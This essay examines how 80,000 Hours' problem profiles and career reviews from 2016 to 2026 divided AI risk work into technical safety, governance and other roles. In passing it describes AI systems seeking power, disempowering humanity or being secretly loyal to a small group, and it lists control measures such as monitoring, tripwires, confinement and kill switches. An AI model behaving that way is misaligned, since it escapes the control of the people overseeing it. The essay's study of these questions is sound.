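# How Career Guides Divide AI Risk Work into Technical Safety, Governance and Other Roles

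## What AI career guides are and what they might teach

AI career guides are articles, lists and advice services for people who want their work to lower the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They explain what could go wrong, name jobs that might help and suggest how to get one. Most sort the jobs into technical safety research, governance and other roles. One publisher is 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives free career advice and has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016.

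The guides are concerned that AI systems may come to do most of the mental work people now do, including AI research, and that this could happen too fast for institutions to handle. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, describes several ways this could lead to catastrophe. AI systems could develop aims their makers never intended and take control away from people, a danger known as misalignment. Malicious people could misuse a system that works as designed, for instance to make a biological weapon. Or a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Researchers disagree about how likely these outcomes are. When Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous".

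### The kinds of work

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, the research and engineering meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Technical AI safety is in turn part of the broader work on AI risk.

Technical safety work includes both alignment and precautions in case alignment fails. A company may train a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to give answers people approve of. This is alignment work because it aims to change what the model tries to do. Engineers may also confine a model to a restricted environment, or plant fake passwords that set off an alarm when the model accesses them. These precautions leave the model's aims unchanged. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* includes both kinds of work among its technical approaches, along with tests of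 what models can do.

AI governance is separate from technical safety and covers work on the laws, policies, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Examples would be a rule that developers must give evidence of safety before they release a model, or a law protecting employees who report dangers. AI security, which means protecting models, data and infrastructure from theft or tampering, is harder to classify. In its profile of power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours listed information security both among the technical safety approaches and as a separate career.

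Operations is the management, hiring, finance and administration that keep an organisation running. An accountant at a safety laboratory, for example, works in operations. Field-building brings people and resources into a field through courses, fellowships and career advice. Someone who runs a course for future alignment researchers does field-building. By this definition, 80,000 Hours does too, because it gives career advice.

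People define "alignment" differently. In a note to the same profile, 80,000 Hours lists six published definitions and says it has largely chosen to avoid the term because of the disagreement. Christiano's 2018 definition requires only that an AI system try to do what its operator wants, so a system that loyally helps a general stage a coup would count as aligned. That system would presumably fail Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 definition, which requires a system to act in the interests of humans. The definition given above is close to Christiano's, so the claim that alignment would be enough to make AI go well is much bolder than it would be under Soares and Fallenstein's.

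### 80,000 Hours and its turn to AI

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and called it High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most. The later name is a rough count of the working hours in a career, which the organisation explains on its About page as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

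Donors pay for all of 80,000 Hours' advice. *Our donors*, a page on its website, lists about £45 million in donations by January 2026. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. No other donor on the list gave more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving also makes grants for AI governance, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads that grantmaking, has discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The foundation therefore funds much of the advice and some of the work that 80,000 Hours recommends.

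The 80,000 Hours website has two main kinds of article. In problem profiles, 80,000 Hours argues that a world problem is pressing and explains how a reader could work on it. Career reviews cover the likely impact of a line of work, who fits it and how to enter it. 80,000 Hours also ranks career paths roughly by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit. It runs a job board, and its advisers offer free calls to applicants they accept. In June 2026, the site menu listed eight AI-focused paths, including governance, technical safety research, security, hardware and field-building, and did not contain the word "alignment".

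For years 80,000 Hours covered AI alongside global health, factory farming, nuclear war and other problems. In early 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people steer the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most valuable mental work. Its staff considered AGI by 2030 plausible and thought the time to bring people in was before governments set laws and norms for it. 80,000 Hours would keep its old articles on other subjects online and still list other roles on its job board, though with a higher bar for including them. It would judge new articles by how much they helped make AI go better.

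Some readers objected. One commenter on the announcement would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with the broad service continuing under the old name. The commenter feared that promising people would now struggle to get into other causes, some of which might matter in a world with AGI. A staff member replied that the site did not reflect how urgent the staff believed AI to be, and that the real decision was what to do with the people and pages they already had.

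As 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI, it also began to cover more of the ways AI could go wrong. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), staff acknowledged that their AI profile had "primarily concerned" systems with goals at odds with human interests, and they added a profile on AI-enabled power grabs. A year later, 80,000 Hours (2026) listed power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks among the issues it now focuses on.

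The audience is large, though no single figure measures it well. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 6.6 million site visits in 2024, 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of the year, 5,498 job board vacancies, and 1,317 advising calls from 9,444 applications. The visits include repeat visits by the same people. In a job advertisement in autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours put the number of people who visit each year at over a million. More than 3,000 people have told the organisation that they significantly changed their career plans because of it. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named it as important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. However, a survey of people who joined the movement cannot show how the site affected those who did not.

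The time people spend on the site may matter more here than the number of visitors. In 2024 visitors spent about 157,000 hours on its written content, or less than a minute and a half per visit. Visits surely varied in length, but the average makes it unlikely that most included reading a long profile. Many people may have seen only a heading, a menu or the top of a list. 80,000 Hours also includes the language models its readers use in its intended audience, so it expects some of its advice to reach people through those models.

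### Two meanings of "the main thing"

A reader could conclude from all this that alignment is the main thing, which could mean either of two beliefs. The priority view is that one more capable person will do more good in alignment than anywhere else. The sufficiency view is that AI will go well once AI systems reliably do what we intend. Only the sufficiency view contradicts the one-branch view, which is that alignment, governance, security and several other things all have to succeed.

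The priority view is a claim about where the next person should work. A hospital with ten surgeons and one anaesthetist should probably hire an anaesthetist next, but it still needs its surgeons. 80,000 Hours ranks world problems in the same way. It looks for where one more person can do the most, given the effort others already make, and judges each problem by its scale, how neglected it is and how solvable it is. A top rank on such a list does not mean that the lower problems can wait until the first is solved.

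These rankings also change with the number of people working on each problem. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its new career guide, says that probably around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while many other risks have only tens. A problem that neglected can rank above a larger one. When 80,000 Hours added power grabs to its list in 2025, it wrote that considering work on them might be even more important than considering work on AI takeover, partly because so few people had started. Someone could therefore give up the priority view after learning how many people work on each problem, without changing any belief about what it would take for AI to go well.

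Todd presents a version of the priority view together with the one-branch view. He told Qureshi (2026) that it had been easy to feel that AI means "the alignment challenge", with little for anyone but technical researchers to do. He still thought loss of control was probably the most important and neglected risk, but he also described work on concentrated power, pandemics and the legal standing of digital minds, and staff shortages in operations, communications and policy. His ranking of problems does not imply a ranking of jobs, because someone who agrees that misalignment is the worst danger may decide that a law or treaty would do more to reduce it than another research paper.

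80,000 Hours has rejected the sufficiency view. Its short primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, says that "No single solution exists to the risks", though it puts loss of control first among the problems. The primer says to expect trouble even if each AI system stays under human control, because economic and military competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions. A note in the profile on power-seeking AI describes a starker case, in which developers learn how to stop AI systems from seeking power for themselves, and a small group then builds systems that do what their makers intend but are secretly loyal to that group.

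The sufficiency view still has some merit. 80,000 Hours itself allowed that power grabs might add little danger if people adequately addressed the other problems on its list. A defender who prefers Soares and Fallenstein's definition of alignment can also reply that a secretly loyal system was never aligned. That reply works, but it broadens "alignment" to include the question of whose interests AI should serve, much of which others would call governance. Two people could then agree on what work is necessary and still disagree about whether alignment is enough, because they define the word differently.

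### Text, emphasis and belief

To work out whether the guides taught readers that alignment is one branch of the work or the main one, we need to distinguish what the authors wrote, what they emphasised and what readers came to believe. These can differ even within a single organisation. In its profile on power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours lists fourteen ways to help, from hardware expertise to journalism. Qureshi's article covers misuse and seizures of power as well as loss of control, but the job board at the end is for "AI technical safety and governance". Neither description is false, but a hurried reader is more likely to remember the second.

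Dated copies of the guides are enough to establish what the authors wrote and when. Emphasis has to be measured by checking which item comes first, how much space each kind of work gets, and which words appear in headings and menus. Experiments on lists and categories can show whether such features tend to sway people's judgment, though most used other lists and other readers.

Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence has to come from readers, through surveys, interviews and newcomers' accounts of what they thought before and after reading a guide. Data on jobs help only a little, because people can take a job without believing it is what AI most needs. A lawyer may go into governance because of her training, and a programmer may go into alignment because a laboratory had a vacancy. Audience figures help even less, since a visit, a subscription or a changed career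 plan can show that the advice reached someone but not how that person understood it.

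## How 80,000 Hours problem profiles divided the work from 2016 to 2026

80,000 Hours released a problem profile on AI in April 2016 and has replaced it three times. Staff announced the original in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. The first replacement was Robert Wiblin's *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), and the second was Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022). 80,000 Hours credits the third, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (July 2025), to Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi. In February 2026 Qureshi added an introductory article on how AI could create the world's biggest problems, which 80,000 Hours also files as a problem profile.

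These texts are evidence of content and emphasis, not of what readers took away. Length is only a rough measure of emphasis, because an author may write little about a subject that another page covers.

| Text | Stated problem | Kinds of work, in order | Approximate space | Statement that technical work is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 announcement | Accidents or misuse involving superintelligent machines | Research to keep AI aligned with human intentions | One sentence | None |
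| 2017, Wiblin | How to make highly intelligent machines pursue human goals safely | Technical research; strategy and policy; complementary roles; advocacy; earning to give | Technical 140 words; strategy and policy 1,200 | Disaster could follow "even if we solve the technical challenges" |
| 2022, Hilton | Existential risks from AI, mainly from power-seeking systems | Technical research; strategy research; policy research; carrying out policy; complementary roles | In the summary, one clause on technical research, two on strategy and policy, and a sentence on carrying out policy | "Even if we find a way to avoid power-seeking, there are still risks" |
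| 2025, Fenwick and Qureshi | Power-seeking AI systems | Main text: technical, then governance. Closing list: governance, technical, then twelve other roles | Technical 800 words; governance 300 | "The solutions aren't only technical" |
| 2026, Qureshi | Five challenges from rapid change driven by AI | No list of its own; links to career pages | None | No such sentence, but only one of the five challenges is about AI systems with their own goals |

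### From one opportunity to five paths

In a brief 2016 announcement, 80,000 Hours warned that machines more intelligent than people could bring catastrophic accidents or misuse. It named only one way to help, describing "the main opportunity" as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's actions and goals in line with human intentions. The word "main" leaves room for other work, so 80,000 Hours presented this research as the priority, not as sufficient. But the research would do little about misuse, because someone who misuses an AI system may want it to follow instructions faithfully.

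In the summary of the 2017 profile, Wiblin listed three kinds of work: technical research to keep a machine's actions and goals aligned with human intentions, strategic research into how governments should bring intelligent machines into society, and indirect help, such as publicising the cause. Later in the profile, Wiblin split indirect help into advocacy, earning to give (taking a job partly in order to donate from the salary) and complementary roles, making five paths in all. The complementary roles were support jobs in a research organisation, from accounting to event management. Wiblin estimated that about half the staff of such an organisation did this work, and thought people underrated it because it was less visible.

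Technical research came first in both lists, and Wiblin explained why: "Ultimately the problem will require a technical solution". He also thought the research was shorter of capable people than of money. Yet he wrote only about 140 words on that path and roughly 1,200 on strategy and policy, partly because the technical section linked to a separate career review, while the policy section had to cover research centres, government posts and how to reach them. Miles Brundage of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute soon wrote a separate guide to policy. Introducing the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin called the guide essential reading for anyone considering a career in AI safety, so he evidently counted policy as part of AI safety.

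Wiblin's case for policy work held even if alignment succeeded, so he clearly rejected the sufficiency view. He asked what to do if machines displaced workers quickly, how to avoid an arms race between countries, and how to keep AI from destabilising warfare. If people handled these issues badly, he wrote, the result could be disaster "even if we solve the technical challenges" of controlling a machine. He also asked how to choose the goals of a system that would transform society. He put this question under strategy, though a broad definition of alignment would include it.

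The 2017 text also emphasised technical work in other ways. Wiblin recommended joining the effective altruism movement to increase efforts to solve "the AI control problem", another name for alignment, so he presented even the advocacy path largely as support for the technical one. He described three people's careers as examples, none of them in AI policy. Paul Christiano was a mathematician who had gone into technical safety research, and the other two had helped to run the Future of Humanity Institute.

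Wiblin also warned that in policy it is "easy to do more harm than good". For instance, telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over rivals might help start an arms race. He gave a similar warning about advocacy, but none in the section on technical research. By 2025 the caution had shifted to technical research. In an endnote, Fenwick and Qureshi reported the concern that some technical safety methods also make AI systems more capable and so leave less time to prepare. Commenters on the announcement of the 2022 profile had already raised this concern.

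### Hilton's 2022 profile

Hilton wrote about existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of control over our future. He listed technical research on safe systems first, then strategy research into the particular risks, then policy research into what companies and governments could do. He added that if this research produced worthwhile policies, people would have to put them in place. Wiblin had described jobs putting policies in place in the body of the 2017 profile but left them out of the summary. Hilton listed operations, journalism and earning to give last, among the roles he called "complementary".

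The whole profile took an estimated 93 minutes to read, so many visitors probably saw only the summary or the headings. Those who scanned the headings could have seen "Even if we find a way to avoid power-seeking, there are still risks", the section where Hilton discussed nuclear war, totalitarian surveillance and dangerous new technologies. But people who came across the profile through a link on OpenAI's community forum may have had a different first impression, because the description beside the link traced the threat to "technical safety issues" and did not mention policy.

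Hilton also estimated that about 300 people worked directly on existential risks from AI, two-thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy or advocacy. In the March 2023 update, he raised the total to about 400 and the technical share to three quarters. The first estimate had a 90% range of 100 to 1,500 people, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the balance had shifted. Hilton told a commenter that he would not count the time he had spent writing the profile as direct work, and described AI safety as "(rightly) a very technical field".

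One commenter thought the profile gave too little credit to policy. Hilton had written that "we're not yet at the point of knowing what policies would be useful", and the commenter feared readers would conclude that AI policy advocacy had no value for the time being. The commenter pointed out that Hilton had praised sandboxing, which means keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world, and that recommending it is itself a policy. The commenter was involved in efforts to get sandboxing into the guidance that the US government was writing for AI companies. The criticism is fair, since a profile can list a kind of work and still make it sound unready. But the commenter was predicting how other people might take the sentence, so the comment isn't evidence of what readers concluded.

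General advice still put technical work first the following year. 80,000 Hours' *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream* (2023) first suggested a technical role in AI safety, and its second suggestion concerned protecting information about how to build dangerous models. But the expected qualifications for technical work had fallen. In 2017, Wiblin had suggested that a good candidate for technical research could complete a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes. By June 2023, the advice was that a great software engineer could be really useful without being an expert in machine learning.

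### Two lists in the 2025 profile

In the 2025 profile, 80,000 Hours divided the work in two different ways. The first is in the main text, where Fenwick and Qureshi describe approaches to reducing the risk. They begin with technical safety and give 17 examples under six headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Designing AI systems to have safe goals | Reinforcement learning from human feedback; constitutional AI; deliberative alignment |
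| Scalable oversight | AI safety via debate; human-AI complementarity |
| Examining goals and capabilities | Evaluations; interpretability |
| Monitoring and controlling AI systems | Chain-of-thought monitoring; model confinement; tripwires and honeypots; kill switches; information security |
| High-level research | Studies that clarify the problem; studies of how AI progress might unfold |
| Other technical safety work | Model organisms; cooperative AI; guaranteed safe AI |

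Only the first two headings, with five examples between them, are clearly about getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The other twelve examples are mostly ways to test systems, contain them, study them or plan ahead. Five is a low count, because some researchers would include others, such as interpretability, arguing that developers have to find a bad goal before they can correct it. But even a generous count would leave out kill switches and information security. The profile presents all 17 examples as responses to misaligned systems that seek power, but only some of this technical work is alignment in the narrower sense.

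Fenwick and Qureshi then write, "The solutions aren't only technical", and say that governance has a huge role to play. They list eight approaches:

- safety policies that AI companies write for themselves
- standards and auditing
- safety cases, in which a developer must give evidence that a system will not behave dangerously in use
- liability law
- protection for whistleblowers
- rules on access to computing power and on the design of chips
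- international coordination
- a pause in building larger models

In the later profile, 80,000 Hours expresses doubt about only the last of the eight non-technical approaches, because it is hard to know when a pause would be a good idea. The profile spends about 300 words on these eight approaches and about 800 on the technical ones. The imbalance in the 2017 profile was much larger and favored the non-technical approaches.

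The 2025 profile divides the work a second time at the end, where it lists 14 roles under "How you can help". Governance and policy come first, technical safety research second and a combination of the two third. The other eleven are AI hardware, information security, operations, executive assistance, communications, journalism, forecasting, founding organisations, building communities, grantmaking and earning to give. Each role has one short entry, so executive assistance gets about as much space as technical research. Just before the list, Fenwick and Qureshi write that readers "don't need to have a technical background".

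The closing list is in the same order as the site's career pages, where 80,000 Hours had moved governance above technical research in 2024. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, which gathers the site's career advice on AI, also starts with work to improve decisions about AI, followed by research on preventing dangerous behaviour, field-building, elected office and security.

The profile's two lists differ partly because the first covers measures against a danger and the second covers jobs. Information security can appear in both because protecting the files that contain a model is a technical measure, but a person can make a career of it without studying alignment. Similarly, Fenwick and Qureshi treat rules about chips as governance but list expertise in AI hardware as a separate role. They also put research on how AI progress might unfold among the technical approaches and forecasting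 among the separate roles.

In its answers to objections, the profile acknowledges that some aims belong to both main categories. A way to switch off a dangerous AI system might come from technical research or from governance, such as a plan for coordinated action to stop software that is already running. The profile lists sandboxing as a technical approach but says it would need support from both technical safety and governance. Engineers can build the sandbox, but companies want products that can search the internet and book appointments, so somebody may have to make companies use it. The commenter had made a similar argument about Hilton's profile three years earlier.

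### How the choice of problem divides the work

The problem an author chooses also affects which work looks central. When Zershaaneh Qureshi introduced the 2025 profile on the EA Forum, the post explained that the 2022 article had treated misaligned power-seeking as the main concern but "didn't focus entirely on it". The new profile does. Fenwick and Qureshi argue for it in five steps:

1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
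2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity.
3. They could succeed.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.
5. Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

Technical work mostly addresses the second and third steps. A system with safe goals has less reason to seek power, and a closely monitored or confined system has less chance of getting it. Governance mainly addresses the fourth step, where Fenwick and Qureshi worry that competition between companies, or between countries such as the United States and China, could lead people to neglect safeguards. Laws and treaties could change those incentives. This argument therefore supports governance as another way to prevent AI takeover, without relying on any danger besides takeover.

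This makes "The solutions aren't only technical" a weaker statement than the earlier ones. Wiblin wrote that disaster could still follow after researchers solved the technical problem, and Hilton that risks would remain even without power-seeking. Fenwick and Qureshi's sentence means that preventing power-seeking will take governance as well as research. Someone who holds the sufficiency view could agree with that if they think companies will not achieve alignment without regulation.

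The 2025 profile mentions dangers that would remain even if AI systems were aligned, but outside its main argument. In a parenthesis near the start, 80,000 Hours notes that AI poses other major risks, which it discusses elsewhere. One endnote links to an article on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over their roles in the economy and government. Another, the twenty-third of 42, links to an article on AI-enabled power grabs and gives the example of AI systems secretly loyal to a small group, which is the profile's clearest reason for thinking that alignment would not be enough.

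Qureshi's introductory article of February 2026 brings these dangers together again in the main text. It gives five examples of the challenges that a rapid transformation could bring. Misalignment still comes first, followed by concentrated power and misuse. Qureshi adds that people might create a large population of digital beings whose welfare matters, and that all of this could drive conflict, perhaps even a war between great powers. Qureshi also observes that the people with the most influence over AI face other pressures, because companies want to move quickly and politicians have elections to win. The article doesn't list jobs, but directs readers to the separate problem profiles and the AI career advice page for those.

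80,000 Hours has covered several of these challenges separately, and alignment is less central to them. Better alignment would not prevent a power grab by people whose AI systems already obey them, and might give them a more dependable tool. Technical work could still help, for example by testing systems for hidden loyalties, but laws and company rules about who may control an AI system become much more important. Misuse poses a similar problem. Qureshi points out that an AI system good at biotechnology could help someone create a dangerous pathogen even if the system needed a lot of human oversight. Safeguards against harmful requests and preparation for pandemics would both help.

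Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to plan a takeover. If people lose influence because businesses and governments no longer need their labour, much of the work will be on economic and political institutions. Digital minds raise the question of what people owe to AI systems, which is mainly a matter for philosophy and law. Hilton set that question aside in 2022, with a note pointing to a separate article on artificial sentience. Qureshi's profile, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, covers an opportunity rather than a risk. It discusses AI tools that could help people think more clearly and coordinate better, and who might be suited to building them.

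Separate profiles have room to describe the kinds of work each danger calls for, which one long article could hardly do, but they also make it easier for readers to miss the other dangers. In 2022, a single table of contents listed both power-seeking and the risks that would remain even without it. By 2025, readers of the main AI profile had to follow a link to read about most of the other risks.

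## How 80,000 Hours describes and ranks each career path

The problem profiles link to career reviews for readers who want a job. 80,000 Hours published its current reviews of technical safety research and AI governance in June 2023 and has revised them since. In both, it tells readers that the path may be the best use of their careers if they suit the work.

### The technical and governance reviews

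80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* bases its case for the career's impact on misalignment. It argues that the worst risks arise "in large part" because AI systems could aim at things we don't want, so a technical way to prevent unwanted behaviour could remove much of the danger. Few people were looking for one. A practical solution would have to leave the system useful enough to compete with less safe rivals and keep working as systems improved. But the field was young and new directions kept appearing, so the staff rated the problem "moderately tractable".

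The governance review begins with a longer list of dangers. In a condensed version for the EA Forum in 2023, 80,000 Hours endorsed technical research and then wrote that "a range of strategies for risk reduction will likely be needed". It gave six possible aims for governance work:

- stopping the deployment of systems that threaten a catastrophe
- keeping AI from worsening other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology
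- bringing AI into the economy with limited harm
- avoiding an arms race between countries or companies
- giving leading developers reasons to cooperate and take care
- slowing development if it outruns safety

The case for governance work depends less on misalignment than the case for technical research does, because nuclear weapons and economic disruption would still need attention if every AI system did what its makers intended. The case for governance was also vaguer in 2023, when 80,000 Hours said the field had no roadmap and few policy proposals ready for adoption.

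In its technical review, 80,000 Hours treats alignment as only one part of technical safety. It describes the field as the search for ways to prevent unwanted behaviour, "including misaligned behaviour", and uses the term "alignment problem" only for misalignment. Its examples of current research include training models to be hard to misuse, controlling systems that may be unsafe, and preventing harm from interactions between individually safe systems. Among the career's downsides, it lists the fact that technical research is "not the only way" to reduce the risks from AI.

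The suggested reading focuses more on alignment than the definition at the top of the review would suggest. It opens with a part of the 2022 problem profile that has "a particular focus on alignment", and it includes a course on alignment. 80,000 Hours also based much of the review on Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*.

Technical safety and governance work call for different backgrounds. Technical researchers need a quantitative education and usually have to program. Strong software engineers can apply for some jobs straight away, while a place on a top-ten machine learning PhD programme would put someone on track to lead research. For governance, 80,000 Hours recommends work or study in fields such as politics, law, international relations and economics. It treats technical expertise as a big advantage and says social and political skills are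 a huge asset in most policy jobs. Citizenship is required or strongly preferred for many of the most important US government posts.

People can test their fit for technical work on their own more easily than their fit for governance. Google DeepMind's safety team told aspiring research engineers that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. For governance, which has no such exercise, 80,000 Hours suggests an internship, a fellowship, a course or perhaps a month of independent research, and then applying for many jobs and seeing how far one gets. A bad result may be weak evidence of low ability, since fit can depend on chance factors such as who one's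 closest colleagues are.

In both reviews, 80,000 Hours warns that the work could do harm. Wiblin gave no such warning about technical research in 2017, but 80,000 Hours now calls the potential for harm the most important downside of that path. Researchers may spend years in jobs that make AI more capable, and they disagree so much about methods that some think others' strategies will increase the danger. In governance, the harm is more likely to come from a public mistake. The examples 80,000 Hours gives include raising tensions between countries, promoting a policy at the expense of a better one, setting a precedent that dangerous people could exploit, and giving the false impression that someone has the risks under control.

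80,000 Hours also says that people who start in technical research might later move into governance, because governance work often benefits from technical training that most people lack. In Washington, even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be more valuable than its holder expects. An undecided student with the right abilities might therefore start with technical work to keep both options open, even if they don't think it matters more than governance.

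### The change of order in August 2024

In April 2024, 80,000 Hours still listed technical research first and governance second among its top career paths. In August it swapped them and gave nine reasons in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*.

Four of the reasons were about demand for people:

- Experts had become more excited about "technical AI governance", where people use technical expertise to shape policy, for example on access to computing power.
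- Many people with technical track records were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there.
- Governance positions inside the main AI organisations had clearly become important.
- The number of governance jobs was growing especially fast, and governments seemed readier to act.

80,000 Hours also considered governance neglected, because it was a less developed field than technical safety and because AI companies were pushing back against policies meant to reduce risk, so sensible policies might need more advocates. California's legislature had passed an AI bill, SB-1047, the same week as the announcement, in which 80,000 Hours recommended its podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an organisation that had worked on the bill.

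Another reason was that good governance would also be needed to guard against risks other than misalignment, such as catastrophic misuse, the possible suffering of digital minds, and totalitarian governments that could last indefinitely. 80,000 Hours thought it "plausible (though highly uncertain)" that these other risks made up most of the potential bad outcomes.

The last two reasons were about why technical research depends on policy. Researchers may need more time to develop safety measures, and decisions to slow down could give them that time. Even after a breakthrough that greatly reduced the risk of misalignment, governments and companies would probably need rules to ensure everyone used it.

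Only one of these reasons, the argument about other risks, directly contradicts the view that alignment would be enough. 80,000 Hours repeated that argument later in the announcement, writing that work on some kinds of misuse might be just as impactful as work on power-seeking AI. Someone who holds the sufficiency view could accept the two reasons about technical research, just as they could accept the 2025 profile's case for governance. Demand and neglect suggest where the next person might be most useful, but they are weaker evidence about impact than they look, because people change fields for many reasons, and some of those who moved into governance may have done so on 80,000 Hours' advice.

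The staff added that technical research was still "extremely valuable" and would easily be the best option for many people suited to it. They also acknowledged "a blurry boundary between the two fields". For example, 80,000 Hours praises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, in its technical review. In the governance review, its example of outside auditing was a testing programme at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Much of the technical governance that helped move governance into first place is work of this sort. The ranking therefore changed partly because 80,000 Hours changed how it classified work that needs technical people.

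### What the ranking meant

The order before August 2024 expressed at most the priority view. The ranking assumed equal personal fit, and in September 2025 80,000 Hours noted that the best openings in a lower path would often be better than most of those in a higher one. Its older article *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* used similar reasoning, singling out ten "priority paths" because the right person could do an especially large amount of good in them. Such a comparison can't show that any one path is sufficient. In addition, the top-ranked path was technical safety research, which is broader than alignment.

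The reviews behind the ranking did not claim that solving the technical problems would be enough either. An earlier governance review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, included alignment in the necessary technical research, but said there were many other important questions "in addition to solving the technical problems". In the technical review, 80,000 Hours repeated Hilton's point that serious risks would remain even without power-seeking. When governance moved to first place, 80,000 Hours stopped ranking technical research as the best path for the next person, all else being equal.

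Readers' impressions of the site's advice may have changed more slowly than the advice itself. In its older article on priority paths, 80,000 Hours wrote that its views had changed a lot and that people's perceptions of its advice took a while to catch up. Someone who last looked at the site in early 2024 could reasonably remember technical research as its first recommendation.

### A longer list without a ranking

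In April 2026 the 80,000 Hours site menu listed six AI-focused paths: governance, technical research, field-building, information security, hardware and China-related work. By June 80,000 Hours had added two more, AI safety advocacy and macrostrategy research, which means studying how AI might transform the world in order to decide what to work on. By October it had added a ninth, grantmaking for AI safety.

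Part of the growth came from 80,000 Hours relabelling some general careers as AI careers as it concentrated on AI. Global priorities research had been in a separate group of "other top paths" in April, and it disappeared from that group when macrostrategy joined the AI paths. The September 2025 ranking already included grantmaking, but as a way to help with any of the world's most pressing problems.

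New reviews accompanied some of the additions. *Macrostrategy research* (Qureshi, 2026) covers the skills the work requires and the organisations that hire for it. Aaron Gertler's *Building the field of AI safety*, also from April 2026, cites history as evidence that field-building works. AI safety barely existed as a field before 2017, and its research now regularly appears at major AI conferences. But AI also became far more capable and famous over the same years, so field-building can't account for all of that growth. When it introduced the audio version, 80,000 Hours suggested that most people who think of AI safety work picture "researchers and policy wonks". If so, people already associated AI safety with governance but overlooked field-building.

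By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had also stopped ranking the paths on its main careers page. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* contains more than 20 guides and tells readers that any of them could lead to a big contribution. Six carry the label "Key bottleneck":

- AI safety field-building
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance

80,000 Hours does not label technical safety research as a bottleneck, and places it between advocacy and China-related work in a mostly alphabetical list. It has split governance work into technical governance, policy research and work in the US government. Of these, it labels only technical governance as a bottleneck.

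The menus kept the 2024 order. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, last modified in September 2026, listed governance first and technical research second, as did the October menu. The careers page no longer ranks by impact, so the menu order may be left over from the earlier ranking.

### Separate reviews for government and policy research

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still marked its reviews of US government work and policy research as "coming soon". It has since published both, and writing separate reviews allowed it to give more specific advice than it could in a single governance review.

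80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* bases its case for impact mostly on the need to carry policies out well. The US government has authority over the leading American AI companies and important parts of the chip supply chain, but it has a record of passing laws that miss their target. Congress responded to the opioid epidemic with major legislation in 2016 and 2018, but the laws mainly addressed prescriptions, and deaths kept rising until 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. 80,000 Hours expects AI risks to change in the same way, and it wants people inside government who can get the details right. It warns of long hours, insecure jobs and party loyalties that can shut a person out when the other party wins.

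It also rates the risk of accidental harm as higher than in most other governance paths. A bad government policy is much harder to correct than a misguided think tank report. Officials might also tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for opponents to dismiss.

The main worry about policy research is that it will achieve nothing. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may be useless. The 80,000 Hours article *AI policy and strategy research* adds that it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a study influenced a policy or whether the policy was good. It gives the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as an encouraging example. The think tank began studying export controls and other AI policies in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and its researchers were ready to testify to Congress when AI development sped up.

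The review covers research such as developing policies, judging their feasibility, forecasting AI progress and doing technical work to inform policy. The technical work includes methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so the boundary between governance and technical safety, which was blurry in 2024, stayed that way after 80,000 Hours divided governance into smaller parts.

### Choosing by skill

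Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out in 2026. 80,000 Hours described it as a completely revised edition of its career guide with a big new section on AI. Todd told 80,000 Hours that most of the book covers methods anyone can use to choose a career, whatever problem they care about, and that relatively little of it covers his own views on which problems matter most. He ranks loss of control and concentration of power highest.

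Todd recommended that people who want to move into AI work within months start with what they are good at. The summary of the interview by Qureshi gives three tracks: operations and organisation-building, communications and policy, and technical research. Specialists such as lawyers, historians, economists and engineers are also needed. The reader takes a short course, picks a track, asks people at target organisations how to become a strong candidate, applies widely and produces a piece of work to show employers. None of these steps requires deciding whether alignment is the most important part of the problem.

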